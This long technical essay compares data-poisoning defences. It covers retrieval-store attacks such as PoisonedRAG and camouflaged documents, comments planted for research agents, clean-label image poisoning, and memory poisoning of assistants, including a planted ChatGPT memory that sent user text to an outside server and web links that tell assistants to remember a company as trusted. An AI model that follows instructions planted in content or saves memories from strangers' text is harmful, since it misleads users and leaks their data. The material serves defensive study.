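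An experiment with deep-research agents, which run many web searches and then write a report, fits the argument. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) simulated editing web pages to promote an item of their choice. The item appeared in a report only when a search had returned an edited page.

The argument holds only if the search program is frozen too. If the operator trains it on users' clicks, a record can influence rankings in which it doesn't appear. Some scoring formulas also depend on the whole store. BM25, which Min and colleagues used for one of their methods, gives more weight to words that are rare in the store, so adding many new records could slightly reorder the old ones.

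Deleting a record ends only its direct effect. If the assistant has already copied the false line into a summary or a user's stored memory, that copy remains and has its own effect. Deleting the record also doesn't undo an email that an agent has already sent. An operator whose assistant searches the open web can block a hostile page but can't delete it.

### How far stored text can move an answer

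The argument shows which answers a record can affect, but it sets no limit on how much the record can change them. Most assistants place retrieved text in the model's input, where a few passages can decide the answer. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a system without defences on a store of 2.68 million passages, with five false documents planted for each target question. The attack succeeded on 79% of 100 questions without any change to the models' weights.

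There is another way to use a store that does have a limit. The nearest-neighbour language model looks up passages that resemble the text so far, notes which token came next in each, and mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

$$p(y) = (1-\lambda)\,p_w(y) + \lambda\,p_D(y).$$

Here $p_w$ comes from the frozen weights, $p_D$ from the store, and $\lambda$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, compared this method with their own and found that $\lambda = 0.118$ worked best on their data. At that setting, no change to the store can move the probability of the next token by more than 11.8 percentage points.

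Suppose the system always writes the likeliest token, and an attacker wants token $b$ instead of the model's choice $a$. Even if every retrieved passage votes for $b$, the attack fails as long as

$$p_w(a) - p_w(b) > \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} \approx 0.134.$$

If the frozen model's most likely token leads every other token by more than 13.4 percentage points, the store can't change which token is chosen. The guarantee is weaker for a system that picks tokens at random, because each token has an 11.8% chance of being drawn from the store, and that risk adds up over many tokens. The limit also applies to correct records, so a new fact may fail to displace an old one to which the model gives a high probability.

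The argument also doesn't cover what $w$ learned before the freeze. Poison in the weights can affect answers even when the search finds nothing. If the model has a backdoor, a stored document can supply the trigger, and deleting the document leaves the backdoor in place. In RETRO, Borgeaud and colleagues' system, the store held text from the same collection as the training corpus. Deleting a false page from such a store likewise removes the copy that the model reads but not what it learned from that page in training.

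### Comparing four designs

An operator can train the shared weights on later data, put the data in a store that everyone's questions search, or give each user a separate store or adapter. The designs differ in how far one hostile contribution can spread and how hard it is to remove:

| Where later data go | Whose answers can change | How long the effect lasts | How the operator undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
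| Shared weights, through training | Potentially every user's | Until the operator replaces the weights | Return to an older model and lose everything learned since, or retrain without the bad data |
| One shared store | Those of users whose questions retrieve the record | Until someone deletes the record and its copies | Delete the record and look for copies and actions based on it |
| A store for each user | Those of the user in whose store the record sits, when a question retrieves it | Until someone deletes the record and its copies | Delete it from that store |
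| An adapter for each user | Potentially all of that user's | Until the operator replaces the adapter | Discard the adapter, or retrain it from the user's remaining data |

A personal adapter has the same weakness as shared weights, on a smaller scale. It affects every answer its user gets, so the user can't avoid the poison by asking about something else. The operator also can't delete one bad sentence from it.

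An operator who stops training on user data and moves it all to a shared store makes poisoning easier to undo but probably also easier to carry out. Mohanty and colleagues' attack on a shared store used five documents per question, while Souly and colleagues needed 250 to plant a gibberish backdoor in pretraining. The two attacks had different aims, but poisoning a store should take fewer documents because the search program puts the planted text right beside the question, whereas in training that text is a tiny part of a huge corpus.

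Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people use an assistant and 1,000 of them ask each day when the last ferry leaves Velmora. One malicious user submits a false time. If the assistant has learned or retrieved the false time, it repeats it in half of its answers. Search finds the record containing the false time for 60% of the questions. This is within the range reported by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, whose agents retrieved a single edited page on a topic in 57–76% of runs. The operator notices after three days. Deleting a record then takes minutes, but replacing the model takes another week.

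| Design | Other users misled per day | Days until repaired | Other users misled in total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training the shared weights | 500 | 10 | 5,000 |
| One shared store | 300 | 3 | 900 |
| A store for each user | 0 | – | 0 |
| An adapter for each user | 0 | – | 0 |

The figure of 5,000 assumes that the attack on the shared weights works. A single sentence probably would not be enough, so the writer might need hundreds of examples from many accounts. An attack on the shared store might need only one record.

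The zeros hold only if the writer can't get anything into other people's stores. Suppose he publishes the false time on a web page, and 100 users' assistants read the page and save it. Over a month, those 100 people ask about the ferry three times in total and get one or two false answers. This does very little harm, but the operator now has to find 100 records in 100 private stores, or rebuild 100 adapters. Averages also hide attacks on one person. Someone who only wants Marta to miss her ferry needs access only to her store, so his attack can succeed while the other 999,999 users are safe.

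### Systems that keep data apart

One objection to freezing is that a model trained only on carefully chosen text would be too weak to use. Min and colleagues provide the best evidence against it. Their system, SILO, has a language model with 1.3 billion weights, trained only on text that raised few copyright concerns. They put everything else in a store that the model consults when it runs. They then measured perplexity on eight kinds of text that their licence rules had mostly kept out of training, such as news, email and clinical notes:

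| System | Average perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---:|
| SILO without a store | 19.0 |
| SILO with retrieved text in its input | 16.9 |
| SILO with nearest-neighbour mixing | 12.0 |
| Pythia, a similar-sized model trained mostly on restricted text | 11.3 |

With nearest-neighbour mixing, the store closed about 90% of the gap to Pythia. Putting retrieved text in the input, as most assistants do, closed only 27%. The models were small and were tested on predicting text, so it's unclear how well a large assistant would do with weights trained on so little data.

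Min and colleagues also tested deletion, using the seven Harry Potter novels. They measured perplexity on each novel with the other six in the store, and again with none of the seven in it. Perplexity averaged 12.9 with the other six and 16.5 with none, compared with 17.4 for the model without a store. Deleting the novels therefore removed about four fifths of the store's benefit, and the rest came from other books.

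Min and colleagues sorted the text by licence, but text with a permissive licence can still be easy to poison. About 59% of the training tokens in this version of SILO came from GitHub, where anyone with an account can upload code. To resist poisoning, an operator would instead train on sources that few people can write to and put the rest in the store.

An operator can add a store to a model that has already been trained. Borgeaud and colleagues froze trained models and added new parts that read retrieved passages. For the model with 7 billion weights, the new parts made up less than 10% of the weights and needed only about 3% as many training sequences as the original pretraining. With retrieval switched off, the model performed exactly as it had before. An operator can therefore investigate a bad answer by switching retrieval off. If the answer disappears, the cause lies in the store or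 in the parts that read it, and the original weights did not produce the answer alone. The added parts also have to be tested and frozen, since they are trained too.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a removable adapter for data that an operator wants to train on. The system starts from a frozen public model with 7 billion weights. Each data owner trains an extra module, called an expert, on its own data, and a router chooses which experts process each token. The full version had eight experts, including the public one, and used four at a time. Removing an expert removes what the model learned from its owner's data. When the researchers removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks.

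That removal is complete only if the operator skips an optional last step, which tunes the router with all the experts in place. After this step, the routing numbers of the remaining experts may retain a slight trace of the one removed. Skipping the step lowered the average test score from 52.4 to 51.3, a small loss that is worth accepting if the operator expects to remove experts.

FlexOlmo makes poisoned training data easier to remove, but it doesn't limit who is exposed before the data are removed. Any user's text can pass through any active expert. Each owner also trains the numbers that determine when the router uses its expert, so a hostile owner could presumably get its expert used for text far outside the expert's subject. Giving each user a private expert would prevent this, but Shi and colleagues didn't test that.

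Min and colleagues wanted to reduce copyright and privacy risks, Shi and colleagues wanted data owners to control the use of their data, and Borgeaud and colleagues wanted better predictions from smaller models. Their experiments show that data can be kept separate without ruining performance and that deletion works as intended. None of these systems was designed for security, and the experiments did not include an attacker who plants records.

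### A guarantee for nearest-neighbour voting

When a classifier combines a frozen model with a store, it can sometimes be given a proven guarantee about the answers themselves. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses an encoder, a program that turns each item into a list of numbers so that similar items are close together. The store holds encoded examples with their labels. To classify a new item, the system encodes it, finds the $k$ closest examples and takes a vote among their labels. If the encoder is fixed, adding examples requires no training.

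One planted example can change at most one vote, because it enters the group of $k$ neighbours only by pushing another one out. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, prove that a leading label with $n_A$ votes still wins against a runner-up with $n_B$ after any

$$\left\lceil \frac{n_A - n_B}{2} \right\rceil - 1$$

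changes to the store, by the same reasoning as for votes among separately trained models. Suppose 50 neighbours vote 38 to 12 that an email is harmless. Twelve planted records can reduce this to 26 to 24, and the email still counts as harmless. A thirteenth can produce a tie. To keep the proof valid, the rule for choosing between equally distant examples must not let a planted record reorder the honest ones, so Jia and colleagues suggest ranking them by a hash of their content.

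The guarantee is stronger than the one from partition voting, where replacing an example counts as two changes. Jia and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten digits, with settings that gave similar accuracy without an attack. They used a variant in which all training examples within a fixed distance of the test image vote. With 1,000 poisoned examples, its guaranteed accuracy was 40.8% higher than with partition voting. Part of the lead came from a further proof that covers several test images together. This raises the guarantee because an attacker may have enough poisoned examples to change either of two answers but not both.

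The number of neighbours limits how many changes the vote can withstand. With 50 neighbours, even a unanimous vote withstands only 24 changes. Jia and colleagues used 5,000 by default, which allows up to 2,499 changes, but including more distant examples lowers ordinary accuracy.

The encoder also has to be free of poisoning. Jia and colleagues used a hand-designed encoder in their main tests because somebody might have poisoned a pretrained one. When they switched to CLIP, which was pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and text, the accuracy they could guarantee on small photographs with 500 poisoned examples rose by 43.0%, but they had to assume that CLIP itself was not poisoned. An operator also has to choose between a hand-designed encoder and a pretrained one that might be poisoned, because the encoders that make a store most useful are usually trained on web data.

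The proof covers only a limited number of malicious records, so its value depends on how hard records are to add. If anyone can add them freely, an attacker can exceed the limit by adding a thirteenth. The guarantee also doesn't carry over directly to an assistant that reads all its retrieved passages together, because one persuasive passage can outweigh the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) comes closer to a vote: the model answers from separate groups of passages, and the answers are then combined. *PRA-RAG* (2026) also combines results from several small groups.

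### One image against a frozen encoder

The strongest counterexample to the idea that freezing protects a system comes from image recognition. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) froze all but the last layer of InceptionV3, a widely used image network, and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. Developers often adapt a large model to a small task this way.

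The attacker wanted one particular image, such as a certain fish, to be classified as a dog. The attacker could add a single training image but could not choose its label. The researchers ran the experiment 1,099 times with a different target each time, and the attack always worked. The added image looked like an ordinary dog and had the correct label, so a human reviewer would have approved it. Average accuracy on the test images fell by 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, too little for anyone to notice.

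The attack works because the encoder and a person can disagree about which images are similar. Let $f(x)$ be the frozen encoder's list of numbers for an image $x$. The attacker makes slight changes to the dog image $p$ until $f(p)$ is close to $f(t)$, where $t$ is the target fish. The last layer then computes a score $g(x) = v \cdot f(x) + c$, and a positive score means "dog". Suppose training gives the poison image a score of at least $m > 0$, in line with its correct label. The target's score is then

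$$g(t) = g(p) + v \cdot \big(f(t) - f(p)\big) \ge m - \lVert v\rVert\,\lVert f(t) - f(p)\rVert.$$

If the two images are closer than $m / \lVert v\rVert$ in the encoder's space, the classifier must label the fish as a dog. The freeze helps the attacker here. Because $f$ is public and never changes, the attacker can make the two images nearly coincide in that space in advance and know that training will not separate them.

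The researchers also trained all the layers of a network, with an altered frog as the poison and an aeroplane as the target. This training corrected the encoder's mistake by adjusting the early layers until the poison image was back among the frogs, while the target stayed among the aeroplanes. To overcome this, the researchers needed about 50 poison images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in. Even then, only about 60% of their attempts to have a bird classified as a dog succeeded. These tests used a smaller network and a different set of images, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for the frozen encoder.

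The perfect success rate with the frozen encoder is also partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues note that an attacker can't generally expect 100% success. With many more clean images than weights, the trained layer might not fit the poison image, and the attack would then fail.

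None of this works the same way on a store, because nothing there is trained to fit the planted record. In a nearest-neighbour classifier with the same encoder, the poison image would be very close to the target fish, but it would have only one of 50 votes. If the classifier used only the closest example, the poison image would decide the answer. For text, knowing the encoder can still help an attacker get a document retrieved, and the risk then depends on how the model uses the document.

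The attack applies much more directly to adapters, which operators train on top of a frozen base. It also applies to smaller components that an operator might train on the encoder's output, such as a spam filter or a program that reorders search results. A system with a frozen base can still contain several parts that learn from users, so an assessor should ask for a list of them and treat each one's training data as a corpus that someone could poison.

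Hiding the encoder or training every layer would not reliably stop such attacks. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) describes correctly labelled poison images that work against networks the attacker has never seen, and *MetaPoison* (2020) reports successful attacks on networks trained from scratch.

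## Protecting a shared document store

Freezing the base model does not protect a shared document store from planted text. An attacker who can add to the store only needs the search program to find the text and the model to base its answer on it.

### How a planted text reaches an answer

A typical retrieval system answers a question in four steps:

1. When someone adds a document, software splits it into passages, and an encoder turns each passage $d$ into a list of numbers $f(d)$.
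2. A user asks a question $q$, and the encoder turns it into a list $f(q)$.
3. The software gives each passage a score $S(q,d) = f(q)\cdot f(d)$, which is high when the two lists are similar.
4. The model receives the $k$ highest-scoring passages with the question and an instruction to answer from them.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions that a planted text has to meet. The retrieval condition is that the text must be among the $k$ passages that the software selects. If $d_{(k)}$ is the honest passage in $k$-th place, a single planted text $p$ meets this condition when

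$$S(q,p) > S(q,d_{(k)}).$$

The generation condition is that the model must give the attacker's answer when it reads $p$.

Suppose the last ferry from Velmora leaves at 22:00, and somebody plants a passage saying it leaves at 19:00. The encoder compares meanings without checking facts, so the false passage can score as high as the real timetable. The model is unlikely to reject it, because the operator has instructed it to answer from the passages. Neither retrieving the passage nor answering from it changes any weights.

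An attack that meets only one of the conditions rarely succeeds. In one of Zou and colleagues' tests, texts that the search always returned but that contained no false answer succeeded for only 3% of questions. Texts that were designed to force the false answer but that the search never returned succeeded for 2%.

### Five texts among millions

Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three datasets, with stores of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages. For each question, they chose a wrong answer and added five texts supporting it to the store. They assumed the attacker could not read the store, query the model or see which encoder the system used. When Google's PaLM 2 wrote the replies, the wrong answer appeared in 97%, 99% and 91% of them, respectively. An attacker who knew the encoder did no better, so keeping it secret offers little protection.

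The set-up favoured the attacker, because the system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five. On the smallest store, about 96% of the retrieved passages were planted. Retrieving more passages helps, but according to Mohanty and colleagues, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time in Zou and colleagues' tests when the system retrieved 50.

The success rate also depends on how the attack is tested. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) repeated the attack with one planted text per question, a smaller store and a different model. The success rate was 48.2%, with a judge model counting a success only if the answer endorsed the false claim. Several things changed at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the stricter counting.

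### Single texts and camouflaged documents

Later attacks need fewer texts or are harder to spot. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question. Mohanty and colleagues list the attack's success rates as 86–98% on the same three datasets.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also planted one text per question and reported success rates of 61–91%. But its main experiments used very small stores, two of which held 200 honest passages or fewer. A planted text has little competition in such a store. Success rates were lowest (61–63%) in the largest store, which had 9,139 passages, although the questions used with that store also differed.

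Qian tested single planted texts in much larger stores, but assumed that the attacker knew the encoder. In the smaller of the two stores, the planted text ranked among the top ten passages for 84.6% of questions and changed the answer for 57.5%. For at least 27% of questions, the planted text ranked in the top ten but did not change the answer.

Many of these attacks plant texts that repeat the user's question almost word for word, which helps the search program find them but also makes them easy for a defender to recognise. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tried a filter that removes such passages, and every earlier attack it tested fell below 12%. It then introduced camouflaged documents, which surround the false claim with ordinary text and don't repeat the question. These still worked on two recent commercial models, even with defences in place.

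| Study | Planted texts per question | Honest passages in the store | Attacker knows the encoder? | Answering model | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 | 2.7–8.8 million | No | PaLM 2 | 91–99%, if the false answer appears in the reply |
| Lu and colleagues | 1 | 115–9,139 | No | Four open models with 4–8 billion weights | 61–91%, by a judge model |
| Qian | 1 | 361,000 and 8.8 million | Yes | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 57.5% and 54.8%, by a judge model |
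| Jung and colleagues | 10 | 5.2 million | No | GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.8% and 55.1%, by a judge model, averaged over seven defences |

Jung and colleagues' rates are the most relevant to current systems, though both commercial models they tested are small and larger models may resist better. In all four studies, the researchers added the texts to the store themselves, so the rates apply to attackers who already have write access and don't measure how hard that access is to get.

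### Posts that research agents find on the web

When an agent searches the live web, its operator does not control the documents it searches. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found that agents keep returning to the same few pages, so it hinders an attacker less than one might expect that they can't control the search engine or predict which searches the agent will run.

Researchers gave three open research agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the web addresses the agents retrieved were on sites where users write the content, and more than half of those were on Reddit. For at least ten of the topics, each agent retrieved the same user-written page for two or more questions. An attacker can find such pages with a few searches and then add a comment.

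The researchers simulated this without posting anything. Whenever a search returned the chosen page, their software added about 13 words to the short extract the agent received, recommending an invented product or business. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old by 2026.

| Agent | Runs in which the search returned the edited page | Reports naming the invented item, among those runs | Reports naming it, among all runs |
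|---|---:|---:|---:|
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The 38–51% in the paper's abstract excludes runs in which the search did not return the page. The last column is the better estimate for an attacker with one comment, and it is still high for 13 words on a single page.

Having the agents read whole pages dilutes the planted text but doesn't stop it from affecting their reports. When the agents received full Reddit threads, three of which ended with about 130 planted words each, 18–31% of all reports named the invented item, even though the planted words made up at most 4% of the text the agents retrieved.

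The attack's success depended heavily on the subject. When the search returned the edited page, 45–100% of reports on roadside assistance recommended an invented service, but at most 30% of reports on cryptocurrencies recommended an invented one. For weight-loss supplements, the search never returned the chosen page. In a separate test with 460 questions about little-studied supplements, 10% of Co-STORM's reports named a compound that does not exist. The researchers ran this test because moderators of supplement forums on Reddit had reported that people were already trying such attacks.

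Attacking commercial agents would have required posting false text on the web, so Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov only counted the agents' citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research. The lower figure suggests that OpenAI's product is less exposed, but an agent can also use a page without citing it.

### Limiting who can write and ranking sources

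The most direct defence of a private store is to limit who can add to it. An operator can require named accounts, let each department write only about its own subject, and have a second person approve changes to documents that the system searches for every user. Someone without write access then can't carry out any of the attacks on stores described above, unless the operator copies their web page into the store. A dishonest employee with write access still can.

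The operator can also limit how many passages by the same author the software selects for each question. If the limit is one, an attacker with a single account can get at most one passage selected, however many texts they plant. The limit would also exclude honest passages on subjects that only one person writes about.

Source ranking gives some sources more weight than others, so the ferry company's timetable outranks a visitor's note. It works only if the records show who wrote each text, and page-level records don't show who wrote each comment on a web page.

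An agent's operator could block all user-written sites. When Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov did this with Co-STORM, the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and a judge model's score for the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They conclude that blocking lowers quality, but the measured loss is tiny. They argue that the score doesn't capture what readers lose when reports leave out first-hand experience. Their argument is plausible for restaurants but less so for medicines, where an operator could reasonably block these sites.

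### Filtering the retrieved passages

Filters that look for odd writing, such as text with high perplexity, do badly against fluent false text. Mohanty and colleagues report that a perplexity filter Zou and colleagues tried on their planted texts had an AUROC of 0.25 on one dataset and 0.12 on another, where 0.5 is chance. The planted texts were easier to predict than the honest ones, so the filter would have removed the wrong passages. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found the same with their planted comments. Removing exact duplicates also failed.

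TrustRAG was the strongest defence against camouflaged documents in Jung and colleagues' comparison. It removes passages whose encodings are suspiciously close together and passages that conflict with what the model learned in training. It did worst on questions about invented news events, which no model could have learned about in training. On these questions it removed 91% of the retrieved passages, and accuracy without any attack fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. Operators add a document store so that the model can answer questions like these.

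Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, take a different approach. Their filter removes each passage in turn, has the model answer again, and gives passage $i$ the score

$$A_i = (1 - s_i) + \lambda\,\max(0, \Delta H_i).$$

Here $s_i$ is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, $\Delta H_i$ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is removed, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The filter drops the passage with the highest score. With five passages, the system has to write six answers before the final one.

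In Kumar and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, a dataset that Zou and colleagues also used, the filter reduced attack success to zero. But the attack was weak even without the filter, since a search program trained to rank false passages lower had already cut success to 7.2% when 10% of the passages were poisoned. Kumar and colleagues made their poisoned passages by having a model rewrite honest ones, and they say the most important next step is a test against Zou and colleagues' attack.

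The formula suggests that such a test could keep planted passages and drop honest ones. If two planted passages both give 19:00 for the ferry, removing either one leaves the other, so the answer stays the same and both score low. If there is no attack and only one honest passage mentions the ferry, removing it changes the answer completely, and the filter may drop the only useful source.

### Tracing an answer to its passages

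Another defence looks for the words in the retrieved passages that push the model towards an answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, measure the influence of a token with numerical representation $x_i$ by

$$\big\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x) \big\rVert,$$

where $x$ is the passage text and $y$ is a standard opening for an answer. The measure shows how strongly a small change to the token would affect the probability of that opening. If the same influential words recur in several passages and pass a second check, the system raises an alarm.

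Chen and colleagues tested this method on Zou and colleagues' attack, with five planted texts per question. In a balanced setting, it caught about 88% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 13% of clean questions. If one question in a thousand is under attack, that is about 150 false alarms for every attack caught. The method measures only agreement among passages, and unpoisoned passages often agree. On 17 questions where at least three unpoisoned passages supported the right answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%. A single planted text would probably go undetected, because its words need not recur in other passages.

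Tracing is more useful for cleaning up after an attack. RAGForensics, an earlier method, starts from an answer that someone already doubts and has a language model search for the texts that led to it. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, it took 5–17 seconds per question, which is too slow to run on every request but fast enough for an investigation. The operator can then delete the suspicious texts, ask the question again and see whether the answer changes.

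### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, the method from *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, keeps a planted text from affecting how the model reads the other passages. By default, the model answers from each passage separately, and the simplest way to combine the answers is a vote.

Suppose a user asks when the last ferry leaves, and the system retrieves ten honest passages. Seven lead the model to answer 22:00, one, from an old timetable, leads it to answer 21:30, and two lead it to answer "I don't know". An attacker plants passages to make the answer 21:30. Each one adds a vote for that time and pushes out the lowest-ranked honest passage, which in the worst case would have added a vote for 22:00.

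| Planted passages | Votes for 22:00 | Votes for 21:30 | Answer |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 22:00 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 22:00 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 22:00 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Tie |

This is the same vote-margin argument as for separately trained models. Two planted passages cannot change the answer, whatever they say and however much the attacker knows about the system. An attacker would need to plant four passages to make the system answer 19:00, which no honest passage mentions.

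Simple voting works for multiple-choice questions but not for free text, where "22:00" and "it leaves at ten in the evening" would count as different answers. For free text, RobustRAG can collect keywords from the separate answers, drop those that appear in too few of them, and have the model write a final answer from the remaining keywords alone. With the default settings, a keyword in the ferry example has to appear in two answers to be kept. An attacker would therefore need two planted passages to keep "19:00" in the list, and the model would then have to choose between the two times. If only a few passages produce any answer, a keyword from a single planted passage may be kept.

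The researchers tested 100 questions of each kind with ten retrieved passages, at most one of them planted. These are the results for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, with keywords used for the short answers:

| Questions | Accuracy of the ordinary system, no attack | Accuracy of RobustRAG, no attack | Accuracy guaranteed against any one planted passage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Multiple choice, current events | 79% | 78% | 69% |
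| Short answers, current events | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |

The loss of accuracy without an attack was small here, but it reached 7 percentage points in one test with another model, and quality scores for longer texts fell by up to about 15 points out of 100. Answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. The guaranteed figures are lower limits for the worst possible attack. Under the attacks the researchers ran, the Llama model's accuracy with keywords was 55–64% on short answers, and no attack succeeded more than 12% of the time.

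RobustRAG's guarantee depends on there being few planted passages. It fell to zero when five of the ten passages were planted. Jung and colleagues found the method ineffective because the ten documents they planted for each question usually made up most of those retrieved. The method therefore works best alongside a limit on how many passages one author can supply.

It also works less well for questions that need information from more than one passage. If one passage gives the ferry times and another the bus times, neither is enough on its own to work out which bus to take for the last ferry. The researchers suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones, but have not tested this.

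### Layers that fail together

Several weak defences may add up to a strong one. Mohanty and colleagues combined three: a screen for new documents, a program that re-ranks retrieved passages by how trustworthy they seem, and a vote among three models from different vendors. The combination cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1% against Zou and colleagues' original attack texts.

They then tested an attacker who knew about the screen. Changing only the format of the planted documents got all 500 of them past it. The attack then succeeded 62% of the time with the defences and 56% without them. The new format made the attack weaker, since the original texts had succeeded 79% of the time against the same undefended system, but the defences no longer helped. On a second dataset, the reformatted documents succeeded 85% of the time with the defences and 86% without them.

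The remaining layers failed because all three models read the same passages, so passages that misled one usually misled the others. Agreement among the models reached 96% while the attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time. An operator who took this agreement as a sign of reliability would have been most confident when the system was wrong. RobustRAG's votes all come from one model, but they are more independent because each depends on a different passage.

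Mohanty and colleagues had expected the last two layers to work as long as planted passages were a minority. On Natural Questions, the layers began to fail when about 21% of the retrieved passages were planted. The attack succeeded 13% of the time when one in five passages was planted, and 42% of the time when two in five were. On two other datasets, the layers began to fail at 25% and 56%, so an operator has to measure the limit on their own store.

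Even combinations of defences that keep working slow the system down. A combination that included better ranking and separate reading of passages cut the success rate of Qian's attack from 57.5% to 25.6%, but answers took six times as long.

### How this compares with poisoning the weights

An attacker who wants to change the answer to one question needs fewer documents to do it through the store than by poisoning the weights, but changing the answers to many unrelated questions takes more. At one text per question, 10,000 questions require 10,000 texts, while a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents can work on any prompt that contains the trigger. Planting comments in posts that research agents read falls in between, because one comment can affect reports on a whole topic.

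A planted text is also easier to remove than poison in the weights, but the operator has to find it first, and a false ferry time may go unnoticed until someone misses a ferry because of it. If the store is important, a log of the passages used for each answer is therefore worth keeping. When a user reports a mistake, the operator can use the log to find which texts to examine and who else received an answer based on them.

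## Protecting one user's memory and personal adapter

If every user has a separate memory, one user's records can't appear in another's answers. Other people can still influence a user's memory, because the assistant decides what to save while reading web pages and files that strangers wrote. An attack that plants text there this way is called memory poisoning.

### How a stranger's text becomes a memory

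*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of saving memories. In one, the model that talks to the user calls a memory tool to store a sentence. In the other, a separate memory manager, usually another model, reads the conversation and chooses what to keep.

In a later conversation, the software may give the model every saved memory, search for those that resemble the question, or have another model choose the relevant ones. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a 2024 blog post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes how ChatGPT at the time listed the memories at the end of its system prompt. The system prompt is the hidden text that opens every conversation and normally contains the developer's instructions.

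Let $M$ be the user's memory, $q$ the user's message and $d$ a page or file that the assistant reads for it. In Pulipaka and colleagues' description, slightly simplified, the memory after the conversation and the answer $y$ to a later message $q'$ are

$$M' = M \cup W(q, d, M), \qquad y = G\big(q', R(q', M')\big),$$

where $W$ decides what to save, $R$ selects memories and $G$ writes the answer. The outsider has no access to $M$, but $d$ is one of the inputs to $W$.

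Suppose Marta asks her assistant to summarise a page about ferries, and the page contains hidden text written for AI assistants. The text causes the assistant to save a note that Marta prefers the company behind the page, even though nobody else has logged in to her account. When she asks a month later how to get to an island, the assistant recommends that company because of a preference she never expressed.

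### Cases on real assistants

Rehberger tried three ways of getting outside text into ChatGPT's memory. A Google document linked to the chat worked, and each of its bullet points became a memory. An uploaded image also worked. Web pages were harder, because ChatGPT read them but refused to call the memory tool. He got around the refusal a few times with indirect requests, so it was probably a tendency of the model, not a rule in the software. Planted text could add dozens of false memories at once or delete all the real ones. OpenAI closed his report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability.

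Rehberger then combined memory poisoning with an older flaw that leaked data through images. In Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a planted memory made the ChatGPT app for Mac send everything the user typed, and every reply, to an outside server by including the text in the address of an invisible image. Because the instruction was in memory, the leak continued in every new conversation. Rehberger had reported the image flaw in April 2023, and OpenAI's first fix that December covered only the web version. The fix of September 2024 closed this route in the Mac app, but websites and documents could still write memories.

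OpenAI also used a separate model, SearchGPT, to read web pages without access to the user's memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how the security company's researchers got past this separation by having SearchGPT output instructions that ChatGPT then followed. Keeping the browsing model away from the memories helps little if the model with access to them follows instructions in the browsing model's output.

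Businesses have tried the same thing for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's assistant with a ready-made message. The message contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft checked AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different messages of this kind from 31 companies, including some in health and finance.

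Microsoft counted attempts, but does not report how many people clicked the links or how many assistants saved the recommendation. It notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time. The links are still hard to defend against because the instruction arrives as the user's own message, so a filter that treats only files and web pages as untrusted would let it through. Microsoft also warns that many of these sites have comment sections, so an assistant that trusts the site may also trust what strangers write there.

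### Attackers with different kinds of access

Two well-known experiments on agent memory gave the attacker more access than a web page does. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) let the attacker write directly to the memory store. They planted between 2 and 20 false records of past tasks in stores of 700 to 23,000 records, and the attack worked only when the user's request contained a trigger. In 81.2% of the triggered requests, every retrieved record was planted. The attack had its final harmful effect in 62.6%, although the abstract gives an average success rate above 80%.

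Even 62.6% may be too high. In one medical test, the agent took the planted action in 21.5% of cases, but the researchers counted the harmful effect in 65.6%. Without any attack, the same agent answered only 37.7% of questions correctly, so some of the harmful effects they counted were probably ordinary mistakes.

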